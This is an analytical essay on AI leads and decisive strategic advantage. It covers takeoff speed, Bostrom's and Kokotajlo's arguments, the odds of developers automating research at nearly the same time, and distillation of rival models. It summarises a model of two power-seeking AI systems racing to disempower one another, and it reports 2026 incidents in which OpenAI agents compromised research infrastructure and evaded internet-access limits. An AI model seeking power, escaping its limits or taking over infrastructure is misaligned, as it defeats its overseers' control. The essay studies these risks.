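Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to acquire it and armed forces able to change how they recruit, train and fight. A state that cannot afford the innovation may seek an ally instead. If the main obstacle is reorganisation, few may adopt the innovation even when it is cheap. Horowitz tests the theory on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battleship fleets and suicide terrorism. Britain pioneered the carrier during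 the First World War, but by 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers, Japan and the United States had overtaken Britain in carrier warfare.

The evidence is weaker for organisational capacity than for money, because capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz measures it in terrorist groups by their age, on the theory that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, argue that size is a better measure. Because the explanation depends on which measure is used, it cannot yet predict which armies would adopt AI quickly.

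In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the strongest case that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. He told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that essentially all sectors of the economy are potential users of such a technology. He argues that the countries that rose furthest were those that spread these technologies most widely across their own economies, which they did by training many ordinary engineers.

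Japan in the 1980s is Ding's clearest example. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls the American fear that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that this didn't happen because the United States had a broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, and so put computers to use across more of its economy. Japan's property crash and ageing population also slowed its growth, so computer adoption may not fully explain the outcome. Ding is also explaining shifts in economic power over decades, while a decisive military advantage might require only one organisation to adopt the technology.

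### How far the precedents apply to AI

A thief who has the plans for a bomb or a turbine blade still has to manufacture it, and the Soviet Union needed years to build a bomb after Fuchs had delivered the plans. Someone who steals an AI model's trained parameters and already has suitable chips can run the model at full strength almost at once. A successful theft would therefore cut the time needed to copy the technology from years to days.

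The thief would still have only the current model. Training its successor takes chips, data and experience of what goes wrong in large training runs, so it is more like casting turbine blades. If developers depend on that experience, a follower could keep stealing finished models without learning how to train a better one.

AI that can do research could either prolong the leader's advantage or help a rival catch up. Unlike an atomic bomb or a jet engine, it could help its owner design the next version, so the leader could keep advancing while followers copied last year's work. But such a system would also contain much of the tacit knowledge that once existed only in engineers' heads, so stealing it would be more like recruiting the whole laboratory than copying one of its products.

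*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on a simulation of competition between two blocs, describes other ways a lead might grow. Wide deployment could produce data that improves the models, and income from AI could pay for more computing hardware. The essay acknowledges that past leads eroded, including the lead in machinery that Britain had tried to protect. The mechanisms it describes are reasons to doubt that leads must keep eroding, but they do not show that this pattern has ended.

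Slow adoption limits the leader as well as its rivals. The United States had no nuclear competitor for 49 months, but at the end of that period it had 170 bombs and a war plan that its own officers did not expect to force a surrender. An AI developer with a seven-month lead would have to build up usable power seven times as fast just to get as far before its rival caught up.

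## Does a faster takeoff widen the leader's advantage?

A faster takeoff makes a lead more valuable if the follower stays the same number of months behind. If the lag shrinks proportionally, the leader's systems are no further ahead than in a slower takeoff, and the leader has less time to use them. Bostrom expected a short takeoff to leave one project far in front. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a takeoff lasting years could have this result, but he later found a mistake in his reasoning about how long leads last. His correction suggests that the answer depends heavily on how much of each project's progress comes from research that everyone shares.

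### Bostrom's comparison of speed and lag

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one. His argument has four premises.

1. Once AI systems do much of the work of improving themselves, they will probably go from human level to superintelligence within a few years at most, and perhaps within days.
2. Leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next.
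3. A project whose takeoff is shorter than its lead finishes before the next project begins.
4. If the two takeoffs overlap, the gap can still become very large, because progress is fastest near the end.

The first premise is the most disputed. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's fourth chapter, gives his reasons for it. How fast a system improves depends on how much skilled effort goes into it and how hard it is to improve. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, much of that effort comes from the AI itself, so the effort grows as the AI gets better. He also expects the system to become easier to improve. He concludes that a takeoff lasting years or less is likely, though he does not rule out a slower one. *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and expresses doubt that it holds.

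Critics of Bostrom who doubt that takeoff will be fast often accept that a fast one would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under Grace's summary of the next chapter, Christiano agreed that very fast capability changes would lead to such an advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Grace observes that people who doubt that one project will dictate the future often doubt that any project could overtake the rest of the world in less than a month.

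The effect of takeoff speed depends on how far behind each rival is. If the takeoff lasts three months, a rival six months behind will not have started its own when the leader finishes, but a rival three weeks behind will start when the leader is less than a quarter of the way through. At the lags of 2026, a three-month takeoff could therefore shut out Chinese developers while Anthropic and OpenAI were still racing each other. The takeoff would have to last less than a month to separate those two.

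The historical lags in the second premise may also be a poor guide. Grace points out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader would then enter takeoff among rivals who had been using many of the same ideas.

### The same lead at different speeds

Under the formula for the capability gap, 2^(L/D), where L is the length of the lead and D is the doubling time, a four-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.6 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every six months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

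That increase assumes the follower remains four months behind. If its lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the factor stays at 1.6 however fast progress becomes.

| Doubling time | Capability ratio if the lag stays at four months | Lag if it shrinks in proportion | Capability ratio in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 4 months | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 2 months | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 16 | 20 days | 1.6 |

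The leader's capability advantage can grow even as the follower's lag shrinks. If the doubling time fell from six months to one while the lag fell only from four months to two, the leader would go from being 1.6 times as capable as the follower to four times as capable.

A constant doubling time also leaves out the acceleration that Bostrom expects. A simple way to include it is to let capability at time t be

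A(t) = 1/(T − t),

where T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. A follower on the same curve, L months behind, has a capability of 1/(T − t + L), so the ratio between them is

1 + L/(T − t).

With a four-month lead, the leader is 1.3 times as capable as the follower a year before T. It is twice as capable four months before T, five times as capable one month before, and 17 times as capable a quarter of a month before. The ratio grows even though the follower stays exactly four months behind. These figures illustrate the fourth of Bostrom's premises, and they imply that a narrow capability gap early in a takeoff is weak evidence that the gap will stay narrow.

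Capability can't become infinite, so growth must fall below the curve before T, but nobody knows at what point. If returns to research diminish early, the leader may never be much more than twice as capable as the follower.

### The conversion window

Suppose both projects face the same capability ceiling, and the leader reaches it a quarter of a month before T. At that point the leader is 17 times as capable as the follower. The gap then closes, because the leader has stopped improving and the follower is still accelerating. The ratio falls to 13 after one month and 5 after three, and the follower catches up after four.

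If the ceiling were ten times as high, the ratio would peak at 161, but the follower would still arrive four months after the leader. The leader would keep at least a fivefold advantage for 3.9 of those months, compared with three months under the lower ceiling. A steeper takeoff therefore gives the leader a large advantage for more of the four-month window but doesn't lengthen the window. A leader that needs six months to build weapons or factories would run out of time in either case.

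A leader might escape this limit in two ways. Its AI systems might also speed up the conversion, which is easier to imagine for a cyberattack than for anything that requires new factories. Or it might use its temporary advantage to delay the follower, for example by sabotaging a training run. In that case, a higher peak could lengthen the window, because a leader with a 161-fold advantage would presumably be better at sabotage than one with a 17-fold advantage.

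Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, reach a similar result with a model of two AI systems that seek power. The first to finish its takeoff prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the other, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it finishes its own takeoff. The first system wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

This condition does not depend on the length of the takeoff. Both systems' takeoffs are the same length, so that length adds the same amount to each side and cancels out.

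In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag is probably a matter of months while attack and defence take days, which makes the chance of a single winner at least 92%. In another, the average attack takes 30 units of time, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. These probabilities depend on assumed inputs that nobody has measured. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour short attack times, partly because cyberattackers tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, though they note that the balance may shift toward defenders as investment grows.

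The cancellation also requires that neither the lag nor the attack time depends on takeoff speed. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare and a defence takes 30. With a lag of 120 days, the attacker has 150 days before the defence is ready, and wins. If a faster takeoff cuts the lag to 20 days, the attacker has only 50 days and fails, unless the extra speed also halves its preparation time. Takeoff speed can therefore decide the outcome even though it cancels out of the formula.

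### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If events move 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, as Christiano forecast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as those 30 years.

Most of Kokotajlo's examples are military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. By obsolete he means that one new ship could defeat the entire combined fleet of the old type. He thinks that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit how many older planes the newer ones could shoot down. He also guesses that Germany in 1939 was as far above the entire world of 1910 on his Elo scale as it was above Poland. Kokotajlo says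 he is not a historian, and battles between ships or aircraft are only part of conquering and holding territory.

One reader objected that a modern army depends on the trade and supply networks around it. Germany in 1939 lacked the fuel and munitions reserves to finish conquering western Europe, and the Europe of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel to keep Germany's tanks moving. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed, or could have reorganised its economy within a year or two and then conquered the world. Even if he is right, a leader whose advantage lasts only a few months would not have a year or two to reorganise. Compressing the scenario by a factor of 100 works only if mines, factories and supply lines speed up by that much too.

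The comparison with Germany also concerns a great power, while many of the projects that worry Kokotajlo are much smaller. A project that spends a billion dollars a year represents about 1/100,000 of world output and would need about 17 doublings to match it. As a counterexample, Kokotajlo cites the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, each begun by a few hundred men. Commenters on Grace's summary replied that disease and many local allies had helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo accepted the point about allies but thought an AI system could find them too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions.

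In Kokotajlo's example of how a project might get far enough ahead, leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries but keep using everyone else's. The front-runner begins a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, they correspond to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast, and a four-month lead would need progress at least 90 times as fast. So the argument is much weaker if progress is 10 times as fast than if it is 100 times as fast.

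### The flaw Kokotajlo found

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that the front-runner had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with more ideas makes faster progress and so adds to its secrets faster than its rivals do, which he had taken as a reason to expect the lead to grow.

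He now compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind, representing public research, provides most of the acceleration for both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. In his example, the leading project makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from work that everyone can use. Its lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply.

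Suppose, for example, that every 100 new ideas double a project's capability, and that two projects each gain 200 ideas a year, almost all from published research. Capability then doubles every six months, and a leader with 67 secret ideas is four months ahead and 1.6 times as capable. If published research speeds up sixfold, each project gains 1,200 ideas a year and capability doubles every month. The follower can now gain 67 ideas in 20 days, so the lead shrinks to 20 days, but the leader is still 1.6 times as capable. This is the shrinking lag in the table above. The fixed lag, with its 16-fold gap, applies when each project relies on its own discoveries.

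With this correction, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo told a reader that his core argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, at least where many projects share in the progress. He still thinks that faster progress shortens the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. He also thinks that one corporation would probably gain such an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he gives no calculation for that threshold.

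Another reader asked whether the advantage should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. If so, the shrinking time lead matters less to the balance of power at any one moment, because the leader in the worked case is 1.6 times as capable throughout. But the leader's conversion window still falls from four months to 20 days.

Public research could also shrink if developers became more secretive. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that when everyone has the same algorithms or source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so one is less likely to get far ahead. But if enough hardware already exists and a single algorithmic insight sets off an intelligence explosion, he argues, openness makes a small group more likely to win, because it needs to add only the last idea to other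 people's work.

### Whether followers speed up too

Even if followers also accelerate, as a common reply to Bostrom holds, that alone does not help them catch up. If one car starts three seconds after another and accelerates in the same way, it stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows. To shorten its lag, a follower has to gain something from the leader or from shared research, and gain it faster than it did before takeoff.

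AI might make that possible. Someone copying an invention starts with clues that the inventor did not have, such as a working product or a published result, so AI systems that speed up invention should speed up copying too. This applies only to a follower whose own AI systems are good enough to do the work. If its human engineers still have to take a product apart and work out how to make it, copying may take months, and the leader will have moved on by then.

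Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more frequent, because people would still change jobs, recruit informants and work inside the same kinds of institution. He was not very confident about this, since new technology could make spying easier or harder. After his correction, he still expected slow leaks to help the leader, but he was unsure whether they would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

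The effect of leaks depends on more than their frequency, because each theft transfers more capability when progress is fast. Stealing a model from a leader four months ahead closes a 1.6-fold gap if capability doubles every six months, and a 16-fold gap if it doubles every month. The lasting effect depends on whether the thief can improve what it steals. If it steals one model a year and cannot improve any of them, then just before the next theft the leader is four times as capable at the slower pace and 4,096 times as capable at the faster one. If it can improve the stolen model at the leader's speed, one theft is enough to draw level and stay level.

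Most real followers would fall between those extremes. A follower might need two months to learn how to run and develop a stolen system, and then match the leader's pace. That delay would leave the leader about 1.3 times as capable as the follower if capability doubled every six months, and four times as capable if it doubled every month. Human delays therefore favour the leader more in a fast takeoff, as Kokotajlo thought. But a follower able to do its own research would face this delay only once, while one that had to keep stealing would face it with every new model.

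## Would several developers automate AI research at nearly the same time?

By November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all said that AI was speeding up their own research, but none had claimed to have fully automated it. Two of them could do so within weeks of each other, though this is less likely than their close rankings suggest. Under simple assumptions, two evenly matched developers have a 20–40% chance of finishing within two months of each other. That chance depends heavily on whether the same obstacles hold both of them back.

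### When does research count as automated?

The order in which developers automate their research matters more than their current ranking, because a lead of a given length is usually a bigger advantage once progress speeds up. The company with the best model today could still automate second, and the company ranked first on public indices already changes every few months.

However, companies would automate AI research gradually, since AI systems can write most of a company's code long before they choose its experiments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI systems did all of it.

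Anthropic's current safety policy sets a threshold based on how fast AI capabilities advance. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from extra compute or other inputs.

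People disagree about the date even with this definition and confidential data. In August Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the confidential version of its findings, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. The plausible dates therefore span at least three and a half months, which is longer than the gap of less than one month measured between Anthropic and OpenAI in September.

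### What the developers report

The best evidence concerns Anthropic, because METR spent 11 weeks studying its internal test scores and training data and interviewing its staff. METR's main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

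Outsiders could easily have missed this. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not yet released when METR published its assessment. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

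Other figures sound more dramatic. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic's own models made those ratings. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR had warned in May that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge such gains. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

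Large individual gains are still compatible with a twofold gain in progress. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If AI speeds up half of a job 12-fold, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic had this problem by June because human code review had become its bottleneck.

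OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday in its research organisation. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

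None of these figures measures how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, so they can't be compared with METR's estimate for Anthropic. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, that meant a model would help about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is the first "externally released" model to reach High, so an internal model may have reached it earlier.

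Google has given less detail. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. That account gives no measurements for either remark.

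The evidence for other developers is indirect. Stanford HAI (2026) put xAI 8 points behind Anthropic on the Arena chat ranking in March, and China's DeepSeek 79 points behind. A model 79 points behind still wins about 39% of votes against the higher-ranked model, but these votes are a poor guide to research ability. General ability is probably a better guide, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers trail by roughly four to six months on Epoch AI's index. If automating research requires a certain level of general ability, these lags suggest that they would reach it some months after the leaders, unless they too have stronger private models.

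### The chance of a near-tie

Suppose two developers each have a best guess for when they will cross the same threshold, and the guesses are g months apart. The error in each guess follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s months. If the errors are independent, the difference between the actual dates follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation s√2. The table gives the chance that the developers cross the threshold within two months of each other.

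| Uncertainty in each date (s) | Same expected date | Three months apart | Six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 36% | 29% | 14% |
| 6 months | 19% | 18% | 15% |

More uncertainty makes a near-tie less likely if developers expect to finish together, and more likely if they expect to finish six months apart. In the bottom row, the expected gap hardly affects the chance of a near-tie. That row may be the most realistic, since OpenAI's target was still 16 months away in November 2026 and the company could miss it by a long way. With six months of uncertainty, a developer that expects to finish three months behind still has a 36% chance of finishing first.

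The errors are probably correlated, because if automating research turns out to be harder than expected, it will be harder for everyone. If the correlation is r, the standard deviation of the difference falls to s√(2(1 − r)). For two developers with the same expected date and an s of six months, a correlation of 0.8 raises the chance of a near-tie from 19% to 40%.

Additional competitors also make a close finish more likely. If all developers have the same expected finish date, each with three months of independent uncertainty, the chance that the first two finish within two months of each other is 36% with two developers and 49% with three. Two months can still be a large lead, because if capability doubled every month, a developer two months ahead would have AI four times as capable as its rival's.

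### What keeps developers level, and what separates them

Leading AI developers share suppliers and methods and hire each other's staff, so their progress tends to speed up or slow down together. A shortage of advanced chips delays every company that buys from the same manufacturer. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of what works with them. The leading developers also build their research agents on large language models, so a basic weakness in that approach would probably stall them all.

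A developer with much better AI may progress only slightly faster than its rival while both are held back by research they haven't automated. Suppose one company's AI makes half of the research 12 times as fast, while a rival's makes the same half four times as fast. By the formula above, the first company progresses 1.85 times as fast as it would without AI and the second 1.6 times, a difference of about 15%. If each company's AI then speeds up the other half as much as it did the first, the first company would progress three times as fast as the second. Two developers could therefore stay close until research is fully automated, and then one could quickly pull ahead.

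Compute could also put one developer ahead of otherwise evenly matched rivals. Companies with similar amounts of hardware may use different shares of it for experiments and the rest to serve customers. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks diminish.

A hidden algorithmic advance could have the same effect. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. This suggests Anthropic thinks it knows something useful that at least some rivals do not. But it is weak evidence of a large secret lead, because a company about to sell shares has commercial reasons to withhold such details anyway.

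Governments could create a gap between developers by restricting one or by giving another privileged access to hardware. A rule that slowed all American developers equally would keep them level with one another but help Chinese developers catch up.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI lost working time in 2026 for reasons unrelated to any rival's technical progress. On July 20, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

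In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. A company can therefore continue other research while one model is paused, although work on weaker models may do less to bring automation closer.

OpenAI announced broader restrictions in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause both other training of its most capable models and their use with tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Anthropic kept finishing internal models in the meantime, though it had paused some of its own riskier training for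 several weeks that summer.

Of these decisions, shelving the release probably had the least effect on how soon OpenAI would automate AI research relative to other developers, since a company can still use an unreleased model for research. A ban on using its best models with tools delays a company more, because research agents need tools to run experiments. Safeguards can slow internal use too. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI widened its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra for coding, it tested the model's behaviour, strengthened the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks.

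A pause of the same length reduces a developer's chance of finishing first more when the finish is near, because the finish dates are less uncertain by then. If two developers have the same expected date and one pauses everything for a month, the pausing developer's chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 41% with three months of uncertainty in each date, and to 24% with one month.

### What a near-tie would encourage

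Developers that believe they are nearly level have more reason to race as automation approaches, since each could lose first place by stopping to fix a safety problem. They may also be wrong about how close they are. If even METR found Anthropic's progress hard to date, a rival without access to Anthropic's data could easily race against a competitor that is months behind.

A near-tie also gives developers a reason to make a deal, because none of them can count on winning. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A lasting slowdown would require each company to check that the others were complying. Outside evaluators could help, but they often need details that a company wants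 to keep from its rivals.

A merger would avoid some of that problem. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. That promise is hard to apply when two projects are level, since neither should clearly give way. Competition law might also block a merger. If two leaders did combine their compute and methods, a near-tie could turn into a single developer far ahead of everyone else.

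How a government intervenes in a near-tie might depend on where the developers are based. If it has two strong developers at home, it depends less on either of them and can restrict one without losing the country's lead. If the close rival is foreign, the government is more likely to oppose any slowdown and to help its own developers move faster.

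## How do a leader's methods and models reach its rivals?

A follower that learns one of the leader's ideas can use it in every later model, but needs months to build the first one. If it instead steals or downloads a finished model, it matches that model at once but may not know how to build the next. Both kinds of transfer help explain why leads in AI have stayed short. However, many transfers happen because leaders sell their best models and employ hundreds of people who are free to leave, and a leader could change both during a takeoff.

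### Publications and product launches

AI companies used to publish most of their important methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design. By March 2023 OpenAI was more secretive, and its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

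Rivals can see what a released product can do even when its developer keeps the methods secret. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought and didn't publish the details of its training. But it said it had used reinforcement learning, and it published graphs showing that o1's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly which methods to try.

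DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, and Alibaba followed within days. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1 along with its weights (the trained parameters) and a description of its method. By DeepSeek's measurements, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

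Some of that speed came from work DeepSeek had already done. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. Like Mansfield's fastest imitators, it had started before the product went on sale. Publishing a method in full spreads the idea much faster than launching a product does. Four days after DeepSeek described how it trained R1, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number game, using about $30 of computing time.

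### Researchers who change jobs

People who move between companies carry unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11% of its staff a year and OpenAI about 18%. SignalFire counted all kinds of employees, so the rates for researchers who know important secrets may differ.

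California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Britain enforces some of them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some departing staff in London from joining rivals for up to a year. A year is longer than most measured leads, so staff held back that long would start their next job with much of their knowledge out of date.

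Hiring a rival's researchers does not always close a gap quickly. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers, some of whom had worked on o1, and reportedly offered some recruits pay packages worth $100 million or more. On September 1, 2026, Meta's best model still trailed Anthropic's by roughly half a year on Epoch AI's index. Meta might have been further behind without the recruits, but their knowledge was not enough for it to catch up.

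Fewer people move between American and Chinese developers. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often a university. Hiring people away from OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore explain little of DeepSeek's progress.

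### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release gives everyone a finished model on the same day, and the developer cannot take it back. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online about a week later, and Meta could not take them back.

These releases rarely reveal the leader's best work, because most of them come from developers that are behind. They mainly help those even further behind. The best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four to seven months, so any company with enough hardware can stay about that close without doing its own research. If developers stopped releasing weights, companies that had relied on them would keep the old models but start to fall further behind, because weights rarely come with the data and training code needed to build a successor.

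### Distillation through paid access

Transcripts of a stronger model's reasoning are especially useful for distillation because they show the weaker model how to reach an answer. A rival still needs a capable model to start from and hardware to train it on, so distillation gives it more than an idea would but less than a copy of the finished model would.

Training on another model's reasoning can work with very little data. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The resulting model, s1, solved 57% of the problems in the same mathematics competition, up from 27% before training. The Alibaba model already knew a lot of mathematics, though, and the researchers had picked the 1,000 questions carefully from 59,000.

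Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that secretly distil a competitor's model, against its terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

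Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes much larger campaigns. Each daily average below is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic observed in 2026 | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
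| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals count exchanges with Claude, not training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their models' work and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. But the totals leave out anything Anthropic failed to detect and anything these companies took from other developers.

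The American government made a stronger claim in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says that distillation was the core of AI development at Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, rather than a supplement to it, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. The agencies infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale shows only how much effort the companies put in, so it doesn't establish how much their models improved.

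Some details in the advisory are also wrong or badly worded. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. At least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek may have used them for later versions but can't have used them for the original R1. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download and use.

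DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some containing text written by other companies' AI. The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's October accusations.

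Independent observers disagree about how much distillation matters. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February accusations, accepts that distillation can help a lab catch up much more quickly, but calls the effect of those campaigns very mixed and DeepSeek's use of Claude quite small. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were few, but Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

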